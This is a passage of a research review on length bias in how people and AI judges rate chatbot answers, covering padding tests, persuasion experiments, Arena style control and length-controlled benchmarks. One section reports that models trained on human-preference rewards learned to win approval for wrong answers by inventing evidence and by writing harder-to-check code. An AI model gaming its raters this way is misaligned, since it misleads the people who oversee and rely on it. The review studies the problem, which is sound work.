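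Reasoning first can also help a judge, at least when the longer answer is wrong. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which one was verifiably better and had another model make the worse one wordier. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was 73.9% accurate when it gave its verdict directly and 83.5% accurate when it reasoned first. But reasoning raised its accuracy on ordinary pairs by about as much, so it may have made the judge better at spotting errors in general. Both versions in Soumik's pairs were supposed to contain the same facts, so there was no error to spot.

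Some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting, since long chatbot answers often have more headings and lists than short ones. Soumik also compared plain prose with the same content laid out with headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose it 57% of the time on average.

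### The judges of 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) tested five current judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. It also included GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 2024 version of GPT-4o for comparison.

Their padding test used 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions. Both answers in a pair were correct, but one was clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo padded one of the two, and the researchers recorded whether the judge changed its verdict. Since judges sometimes change their minds when they see exactly the same prompt twice, the researchers subtracted those changes:

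$$E = \text{share of verdicts changed by padding} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

If a judge changes 12 of 100 verdicts after padding and 2 of 100 when it judges the same answers again unchanged, $E$ is the difference, 0.10. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if the whole 95% interval for $E$ was above 0.05.

An older benchmark, CALM, padded only the worse answer. This can reveal a bias toward padding, because a judge with that bias may switch to the worse answer. But it misses a bias against padding, which only makes the judge more likely to choose the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer.

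GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, as it had in 2023. The 2026 judges marked it down, and all five met the definition of bias when the padded answer was the better one. Before any padding was added, they had chosen the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time, so padding reversed some verdicts that had not been close.

Whether that counts as a mistake is debatable. The two answers were equally correct and differed only in clarity, so a judge could be right to switch if padding made the clearer answer the less clear one. But every judge had instructions to ignore length. No people judged these pairs, so the results can't show whether the new judges dislike padding more than people do. The judges did shift in the same direction as the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, who usually preferred the shorter version.

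By contrast, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images as well as text, and found that some strongly favoured a wordier version with the same meaning. As a group, the judges were swayed more by wordiness than by the order of the answers.

Cheaper judges may also behave differently. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. The typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much to run as these models. Only three of the eight were biased when the better answer was padded. They also cite an earlier test in which one of the eight, Jev, did not prefer the longer of two answers but became 8.8 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborately written.

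The study left out reward models, which supply the scores in preference training, because most of its bias tests don't work on a model that scores one answer at a time. The change it found in AI judges may therefore not extend to reward models.

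## Do raters lean on length when they have little time to check?

Raters probably do, but the evidence is indirect. In persuasion experiments from the 1980s, readers who had little at stake, or who knew little about the topic, often responded to how much a message contained. More recently, people working to a time limit approved many wrong answers from chatbots. But none of these experiments gave some readers more time than others, so time pressure is a likely but unproven cause of length bias.

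### Why length is a tempting shortcut

To check whether answer B to a visa question lists the right six documents, a rater has to look up the consulate's rules and compare the lists. The rater can see at a glance that B is longer than A. A rater with only thirty seconds has to go by what is visible in that time, such as the answer's length and the number of points it seems to make.

Relying on length can be reasonable. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) suggests that people learn from experience to treat longer arguments as stronger. If strong cases usually come with longer and more detailed arguments, length is a fair sign of strength for anyone with nothing better to go on. The rule fails once a chatbot has learned to write longer answers without making them stronger.

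A simple model shows how time should matter. Suppose a rater judges an answer partly by its length and partly by checking it for $t$ minutes. The standard rule for averaging two measurements weights each by its precision. If the errors in the two are unrelated, length gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{k}{k+t}$$

where $k$ is the number of minutes of checking that would tell the rater as much as the length does. With $k$ at 1, length makes up half of the judgement after one minute of checking, a quarter after three and a tenth after nine.

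But $k$ depends on the rater. Someone who knows nothing about visas and has no source to consult learns very little from rereading the answer, so $k$ is large and extra time barely changes the weight. Too little time and too little knowledge can therefore produce the same bias, but giving raters more time would remove it only if lack of time was the cause. Padding may also increase $k$, because each minute of checking then covers a smaller part of the answer.

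### Nine arguments or three

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the best-known experiment on this question in 1984. They theorized that people form opinions either by weighing the arguments (the central route) or by relying on a simple cue, such as the number of arguments (the peripheral route). A Japanese-language summary, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), describes the experiment.

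In one experiment, 168 students read a message in favour of a new graduation exam at their university. Some learned that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, when it could hardly affect them. The message contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. The students rated the proposal on scales such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

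When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected students' opinions but their quality didn't. When it was a year away, quality mattered and the number had no overall effect. Among these more attentive students, extra arguments made a message more persuasive if the arguments were strong and less persuasive if they were weak.

Nine weak arguments are a reasonable stand-in for a padded answer. Students who had nothing at stake, because the exam was ten years off, judged the message more favourably because of them, while students who might have to sit the exam judged it less favourably. A paid rater judging visa advice won't have to rely on it, and so is more like the students with nothing at stake.

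Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) had found the same pattern with a different cue. Students with little at stake relied mainly on whether the source was an expert, while those with more at stake relied mainly on the quality of the arguments. The number of arguments is therefore only one of several signs an inattentive reader might use.

Other experiments fit this pattern less well. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality. To get some students involved, the researchers let them vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect on anything the researchers measured.

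*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) describes an experiment in which six arguments changed opinions more than two did among people who expected to discuss the topic later. These readers had the most reason to pay attention. If the extra arguments are good, a careful reader should find them persuasive, as Petty and Cacioppo's attentive students did. So a rater who prefers the answer with more points isn't necessarily hurrying.

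### The same arguments in more words

A nine-argument message has more content than a three-argument one, so Petty and Cacioppo's comparison resembles B against A. Wood and colleagues came closer to C against A. They gave 120 psychology students an interview in which a biology student argued against protecting the environment. Every version made three arguments, but the long versions used about 160 words and the short ones 70 to 85. The long versions had some extra detail, though students in a pilot test rated the long and short arguments about equally strong.

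Wood and colleagues had already given the students two minutes to list facts they believed about environmental protection and another two to list things they had done about it. They divided the students into three groups by the length of these lists. The table shows opinions after reading on a 15-point scale, averaged from the paper's results for each version. Higher numbers mean that readers had moved further towards the speaker's view. The average before reading was 2.2.

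| What readers could recall about the topic | Long wording | Short wording | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| A moderate amount | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| A lot | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Extra words moved the least knowledgeable readers by 1.5 points and had almost no effect on the others. The most knowledgeable readers responded to the strength of the arguments instead. This is what the shortcut theory predicts, but each version had only about ten readers from each group, and the difference between groups in the effect of length was not significant (p of about 0.17). The students' knowledge also wasn't randomly assigned, and in a pilot test those who could recall more also cared more about the topic.

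Another result makes this experiment harder to apply to chatbot raters. The students rated how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the message was, and doubling its length had no significant effect on these ratings in any group. It did make the speaker seem somewhat more expert. Chatbot raters have to judge an answer, so their task is closer to rating the message than to changing an opinion.

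Repetition may also sway raters by making claims familiar. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, in *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, report three studies in which people saw arguments once or twice. Repeated arguments were more persuasive, presumably because familiar statements seem more valid. Answer C, with its repeated list, could benefit from this even if the rater never noticed its length.

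### Three minutes to check an answer

The reading-comprehension experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence on how people rate chatbot answers under a time limit. Each question was based on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model picked one and argued for it, and a rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already established the correct answer.

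At 250 words a minute, such a passage takes about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes a rater could read at most a fifth of it, and less if they also read the model's argument, so most of the checking must have been searching and skimming.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 35 who did well enough in training. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to be careful, and on average they used the full three minutes.

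The researchers compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions. They ran the experiment with two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. They also ran a programming version, in which ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The last column is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

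| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rater error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When raters judged answers from the model trained with Chatbot Arena votes, they did hardly better than chance (a 50% error rate), and with the other reward model they did worse. After the Chatbot Arena training, 76% of raters made more errors than before.

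The experiment doesn't show that hurried raters are fooled by long answers. All raters of a given task had the same time limit, so we don't know how they would have done with more time. Wen and colleagues also don't report how long the arguments were. When they read through the arguments, they found that the trained model was better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one line of argument. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. Invented quotations may well have made the arguments longer, but the raters' comments suggest that the evidence persuaded them rather than the length.

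The two reading experiments suggest that giving labellers more time isn't enough to prevent the problem. The people who supplied the judgements for the second reward model had no time limit and were told to do their best. Yet training with that model raised the approval of wrong answers by 24 points, as much as training with Chatbot Arena votes did, and raised the error rate by twice as much. This isn't a clean test of time, because the two reward models also differed in other ways, such as the kind of text they had learned from.

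Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for correct answers, which developers can rarely do in practice. The model answered correctly more often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure". So a three-minute limit doesn't by itself make people approve more wrong answers. The large increases in these experiments came when raters had that limit and the model was trained on a reward that imitated imperfect human judgement.

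The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more errors. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Raters could no longer find the mistake by reading and had to rely on a few tests, which the programs often passed. Wordy prose could similarly make errors take more work to find.

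### Programmers with twenty minutes

Wen and colleagues cite an early version of *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that people approve wordy but flawed answers. In that study, researchers compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, with accepted human answers to 517 programming questions. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, and the human answers averaged 214. The researchers judged that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unneeded text.

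Twelve programmers, mostly students, then rated pairs of answers to some of these questions. Each got through about five pairs in the 20 minutes allowed, or roughly two minutes per answer, including any time spent running code, searching the web and filling in the ratings. They failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

In interviews, seven of the twelve participants said that the logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made wrong answers seem right. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the study found no significant link between knowing the topic and spotting the errors. These reasons fit the idea that a thorough-looking answer makes people less wary, but people don't always know why they made a mistake.

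The programmers didn't favour the wordier source, though. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers as more concise (4.2 against 3.7 out of 5). When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance.

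Kabir and colleagues found that programmers with about two minutes per answer missed many errors. Because the study varied neither length nor time, it doesn't show that wordiness made them miss more. Overall, the programmers preferred the source that tended to write less.

### Too little time or too little knowledge?

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of a chatbot's explanations and found that participants were more confident in its answers when the explanations were longer. Their results were about 25 times as likely if longer explanations inspire more confidence than if length makes no difference. They suggest that participants read shallowly and judged accuracy by simple cues such as length, citing Petty and Cacioppo's experiment in support.

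Participants plausibly read the answers shallowly. They were paid $5 or $8 for 40 questions, at about $12 an hour, or 40 to 60 seconds per question. But they had good reason not to read more closely, because they mostly couldn't have checked the answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the chatbot's answer, they did no better than the chatbot. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions. In terms of the model above, $k$ was probably large, so more time would have done little to reduce the effect of length.

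Length can also impress people who are well placed to check, such as the evaluators in the peer-review trial.

Studies that compare answers with and without an explanation give mixed results on confidence:

- *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 once they saw the model's explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.
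- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Their confidence was practically the same with either of two kinds of explanation (5.7 and 5.8 out of 7) as with none (5.8).
- *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that explanations increased trust when people ranked answers side by side. The effect disappeared when they rated each answer separately.

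The difference between ranking and rating matters for preference training, which mostly uses side-by-side choices. If that difference also holds for length, training data could contain a preference for longer answers that hardly affects how much people trust an answer they see on its own.

Time spent is a poor guide to how well people check. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports almost no correlation between time and accuracy among people judging factual claims (0.10, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match). Among those who saw only a model's explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so slower judgements tended to be less accurate. People slow down when they are unsure, so this doesn't mean that thinking longer made them less accurate. The same tendency hides any benefit of the extra time, and only an experiment that assigns time at random can avoid this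 problem.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) varied how hard explanations were to take in by showing them on a screen or reading them aloud. It tested how well people could tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones, with 75 people in each condition. Longer explanations helped people more than concise ones on a screen, but made them less accurate when read aloud. Listeners can't skim or easily go back, so the extra text may have become a burden. The experiment measured accuracy rather than preference, but it shows that the value of extra words can depend on how much effort they take to process.

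### An experiment on rating time

A direct test would need to show raters pairs of answers like those in the visa example and randomly assign each rater a time limit per pair, such as 30 seconds, three minutes or ten minutes. Each pair should stay on screen for exactly that long, because raters who can leave early may not use the extra time.

If the values of a needed point ($a$) and of 100 extra words ($b$) can change with the number of minutes $t$ that raters have, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

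$$P(C \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5\,b(t)}}, \qquad P(B \succ C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\,a(t)}}$$

If hurry causes length bias, $b$ should fall and $a$ should rise as raters get more time. Hurried raters might instead dislike long answers because of the extra reading, in which case $b$ would rise with time.

If neither changes, the raters may lack the knowledge to use the extra minutes. The researchers could test this by giving half of the raters in each group the consulate's own list of documents, which would make checking quick and easy. If the list weakens the preference for C and extra time doesn't, developers who want to reduce length bias should give raters better reference material instead of longer deadlines.

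The experiment would need many different questions and several kinds of filler, since raters may recognize a repeated list as filler more quickly than a paragraph of sensible general advice. Suppose hurried raters choose C over A 62% of the time and unhurried raters do so 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 265 raters making one choice each. If unhurried raters instead chose C 56% of the time, each group would need about 1,050.

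## What can user votes show about length?

User votes show that longer answers win more often, and researchers can use them to estimate how much more often. The votes can't show whether the longer answers were better, because the usual analyses measure an answer's length but not what the extra words contain. Votes have an advantage over paid ratings because the voters usually wrote the questions themselves and know what they wanted to find out.

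### From votes to scores

The best-known collection of votes comes from Chatbot Arena. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and a company now called Arena runs it. Visitors ask a question, vote on two anonymous answers, and learn the chatbots' names only afterwards (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Arena ranks chatbots from these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives one score to each chatbot rather than to each answer. Arena uses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose chatbot X beats Y in 73% of votes, and Y beats Z in 73%. The best-fitting scores put X one point above Y and Y one point above Z. X should then beat Z in about 88% of votes, even if no user has compared the two.

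These scores reflect anything that wins votes, including accuracy, completeness, tone and length. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced "style control", which gives length a score of its own:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the chatbots' scores, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight of length, estimated along with the scores. LMSYS added similar terms for headers, lists and bold text. With these terms, the scores are meant to show how often each chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

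Dividing by the combined length makes the difference in length relative. Visa answer B has 250 words and A has 100, so the fraction is 150/350, or about 0.43. Answers of 1,150 and 1,000 words also differ by 150 words, but their fraction is only about 0.07.

The remaining symbol, $s$, sets the scale. LMSYS writes only that it normalizes the fraction. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which adapts the method, describes this step as standardizing, so $s$ is the fraction's standard deviation across all votes. One unit is one standard deviation of relative length.

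### What LMSYS found in 2024

LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with these weights:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two chatbots are otherwise evenly matched, and one writes an answer that is longer by one standard deviation, its chance of winning is

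$$\sigma(0.249) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.249}} \approx 56\%$$

The same step in the number of lists raises the chance to only about 51%. Adding length to the formula cut the weight of lists by nearly three quarters, but adding formatting hardly changed the weight of length. Much of the apparent preference for lists therefore reflected a link between votes and length.

An advantage of six percentage points is modest for a single vote, but it can move a chatbot a long way up or down a crowded ranking. These are four of the chatbots that moved:

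| Chatbot | Original rank | Length control | Formatting control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

How far a chatbot moves in the ranking depends on its own style as well as on the weights. Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the ranking controlled for formatting and two when it controlled for length, so plain layout seems to have lowered its rank more than brevity did. The top two chatbots kept their places in every version of the ranking, so their lead didn't depend on these features.

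Many users had suspected that GPT-4o-mini ranked too high and Claude too low, and the new ranking matched their suspicions. That makes the adjustment look right, but it doesn't prove that the votes GPT-4o-mini lost were undeserved.

### Scale AI's users

The company Scale AI found a strong link between length and winning in its own chat application (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). During ordinary conversations, users sometimes saw two answers side by side, one from the chatbot they had been using and one from another. They could prefer either answer or rate both as good or both as bad. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

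The two figures don't add up to 100% because of ties. If it makes no difference which answer is on the left, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, or six minutes of reading. Answers that differ this much in length probably also differ greatly in content, so the 67% win rate is weak evidence of what 150 words of filler would do. The win rates also combine different chatbots. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers and were popular, so some longer answers may have won because Gemini was better in other ways.

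Scale AI also ranked the chatbots with a length term like LMSYS's, except that it used the plain difference in tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from second to share first place. Scale AI concludes that Gemini was popular partly because of a bias towards longer answers. But the Gemini models would have fallen in the same way if their extra text had been useful, and the company acknowledges that factors it didn't measure could explain the link between length and votes.

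Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may unconsciously see a wait as a sign of careful thought, much as a rater might see length as a sign of effort. But long answers usually take longer to finish, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Do stronger chatbots simply write more?

If the best chatbots also write the most, length will seem to win votes even if voters ignore it. Liu (2026) looked for this effect in about 98,000 Arena votes by predicting the winner from 11 features of the text, such as word count and bold text. Word count was the strongest predictor. But its weight was 0.58 when one chatbot was much stronger than the other, and 0.14 when their overall win rates were within five percentage points.

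This suggests that much of the link between length and winning comes from differences between chatbots. But the test probably understates how much length itself matters. Suppose voters reward length, and two chatbots have equal win rates although one writes much more. The wordy one must then be worse in other respects, or it would win more often. When voters compare the two, those weaknesses offset the advantage of its extra length.

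Style control handles this better because each chatbot's score accounts for whatever is constant about it, including its usual length. Zilinskas and colleagues used it on 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. They adjusted for which chatbot wrote each answer and for the answer's formatting, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. A difference of one standard deviation in length still raised the longer answer's odds of winning by 8.3%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 52%.

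That is much less than LMSYS's 56%, but the figures aren't comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference in tokens and adjusted for more features, some of which overlap with length. The effect also differed greatly between short and long answers, which their single figure doesn't show. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones.

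The adjustment can still rearrange a ranking. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### AlpacaEval and the Arena ranking

Arena votes have also served as a test of length control itself. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts on a chatbot $m$ and the baseline $b$:

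$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms are the chatbots' general strengths, and the last term allows for some questions being harder than others. The middle term is the effect of length. Its $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already far longer than its rival gains almost nothing from another hundred words. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

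Length control made the benchmark much harder to game. It cut the gap between the win rates of GPT-4's concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10 (41.9% for concise, 51.6% for detailed).

Adjusting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chatbots and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A chatbot's two ranks typically differed by about 3.8 places before the adjustment and 2.2 after it. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

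The improvement suggests that GPT-4 gave length more credit than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters gave it the right amount. Suppose GPT-4 and the voters agree on everything except length, and one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.6 to an answer's score with GPT-4 and 0.2 with the voters. Removing GPT-4's credit for length shrinks the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.2, so the two rankings move closer together even though the voters still reward length. On these assumptions, length control improves the match whenever the voters' preference for length is less than half of GPT-4's.

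Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the comparison used votes with no adjustment for length. Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may focus on surface features. They say the original AlpacaEval did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. They changed their minds when developers began to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

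A benchmark can also correlate highly with Arena without treating length correctly. Auto-Arena, a paper introducing a rival benchmark, compared several tests on 13 chatbots. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.903 with Arena, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which answer length plays no part, had 0.901. Strong chatbots tend to do well on everything, so most reasonable tests will rank chatbots in roughly the same order.

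### When length brings content

All of these adjustments have the same weakness. Suppose, as in the visa example, that a needed point is worth $a$ and 100 extra words are worth $b$, and that 100 extra words bring $k$ needed points on average. A regression that includes length but no count of the points will find that 100 words are worth roughly

$$b + ak$$

The first part is length bias, and the second is fair credit for content. The votes and the lengths give only the total.

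Suppose one chatbot's answers average 200 words longer than another's, and the regression estimates that 100 words are worth 0.5. The wordier chatbot leads by 1 and wins 73% of the votes. Length control subtracts the whole lead, leaving the two tied. If voters were rewarding padding ($a = 0$, $b = 0.5$), the tie is correct. If they cared only about content, and each 100 words supplied one needed point ($a = 0.5$, $b = 0$, $k = 1$), the adjustment removes a lead that the chatbot earned. The votes are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them won't show which one is true.

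In the post that introduced style control, LMSYS warns that length may correlate with real quality. Its example is a reasoning question, where an answer that shows its working is both longer and better.

Giving each chatbot its own score doesn't solve the problem either. That score already reflects the chatbot's usual length, so the regression estimates the weight of length mainly from answers that are unusually long or short for the chatbot that wrote them. Some of those answers are short because the chatbot refused the question or misunderstood it, and they deserve to lose. The regression then uses the same weight to correct for differences in the chatbots' usual lengths, which may have different causes. Zilinskas and colleagues list refusals and correctness among the things their adjustment can't remove.

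To create an extreme case, Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set won 3.7% of comparisons. Length control raised that to 25.9%, because the formula treated the losses as an effect of shortness rather than of the missing text. A safeguard meant to limit large length effects reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

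### Checking votes against other measures

If length and formatting only bias the votes, adjusting for them should make a ranking agree more closely with tests that style can't affect. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks of ability. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 chatbots was 0.717 for the unadjusted ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. The full adjustment lowered the correlation on six of the seven benchmarks.

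This is weak evidence that style control removes real quality. The benchmarks had only 10 to 38 chatbots in common with the ranking. The full adjustment also included vocabulary and readability, so length may not have caused the drop. Most of the benchmarks test whether a chatbot can solve hard problems, not whether its answers include what the asker needs. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that neither ranking is clearly better and recommend publishing both.

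*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) supports the opposite view. It compares which answers to clinical cases were preferred with how the answers scored on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference scores were negatively associated with safety scores, so greater safety doesn't explain why longer answers were preferred. They may still have been more complete, since an answer can cover more of what a patient needs and also contain a dangerous mistake.

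### Arena since 2024

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. In July 2026 it was publishing its text ranking both with and without style control. Arena also extended the method to control for emoji and tone. It reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 then fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose tone was more neutral, rose.

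*MedArena* (2026) applies the same method to clinicians' votes and adds a term for whether an answer contains citations. Arena-Hard's second version also has a built-in length term, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses it to check that a new training method's advantage over two rivals doesn't depend on longer answers.

Arena does not apply style control everywhere. In August 2025 it made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for chatbots that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added terms for two other biases in votes it had begun to collect during ordinary chats. Users tended to favor the answer on the left, and to favor chatbots from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

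Adjusting for position is much easier to defend than adjusting for length. An answer doesn't become more useful by appearing on the left, so correcting for that position's advantage doesn't remove any difference in quality.

In July 2026, Arena also began publishing early scores from a reward model trained on millions of its votes. Arena reports a rank correlation of more than 0.98 between these scores and the later scores from real votes. As with AlpacaEval, this correlation can't show whether the voters themselves are biased.

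### The missing experiment

LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of the effects of length and formatting. Arena does not seem to have published one. Its changelog, which has recorded every change to the ranking method since July 2025, listed no such trial as of late October 2026. Arena's later analysis of emoji and tone was observational. Arena may have run a trial privately, and it does experiment on its users' chats. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two random chatbots.

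Researchers in other areas have replaced this kind of adjustment with an experiment. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined whether training a model's style also changed how often its answers contained disclosures. The training had made answers about a tenth as long, and the researchers found that adjusting for length over-corrected because the change in length was an effect of the training. They instead told each version of the model to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and compared the versions' answers at each requested length.

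Asking for a longer answer usually changes its content too, so testing the effect of padding would need a different design. Arena could occasionally take one chatbot's answer, add filler to a copy, and show the user both versions in random order. This would be the comparison between visa answers C and A, with the person who asked the question as the judge. If users chose the padded version 56% of the time, Arena would need about 540 votes, not counting ties, for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level.

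## When does the preference for longer answers level off or reverse?

The preference for longer written answers seems to weaken as answers get longer, but the large collections of votes don't show it reversing on average. It appears to reverse for some people, and people also prefer the shorter text when careful cutting has improved it. Listeners find an answer too long more often than people who read the same text.

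### What would show a change

The preference for longer answers levels off if added words raise judged quality by less and less, until they add almost nothing. It reverses if, past some length, more words lower judged quality. Telling these apart requires comparing answers of at least three lengths to the same question. Suppose raters prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word one 70% of the time. The preference has levelled off if they split evenly between the 300-word answer and a 900-word one, and reversed if only 40% choose the 900-word answer.

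Most analyses of votes can't detect whether the preference levels off or reverses, because they give length a single weight and so assume the form of its effect in advance. An exception is the analysis of French votes by Zilinskas and colleagues, in which extra length raised the odds of winning about seven times as much among shorter answers as among longer ones. That is consistent with levelling off. In Scale AI's application, the longer answer still usually won when the two answers differed by 2,000 tokens.

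True quality may peak at a different length from judged quality. If an answer is most useful at 300 words but raters prefer longer answers up to 600, preference training will push the chatbot's answers well past 300 words.

### How many facts a reader wants

A measure called F1@K gives a simple account of why more text might help at first and then stop helping. Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and researchers still use it to evaluate training methods, as in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the full formula. If an answer states $T$ facts and evidence supports $S$ of them, then

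$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision, and $R_K$ is recall, which here counts supported facts only up to $K$, the number the reader wants. The score is 0 if no fact is supported.

Suppose a short answer states 20 facts, 19 of them supported, and a long answer states 40, 32 of them supported.

| Facts wanted | Short answer: precision, recall | Short answer: score | Long answer: precision, recall | Long answer: score |
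|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.95, 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 |

The short answer is better for a reader who wants 20 facts, but the long one is better for a reader who wants 23 or more.

The formula also shows when one more fact is worth adding. As long as an answer has fewer than $K$ supported facts, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

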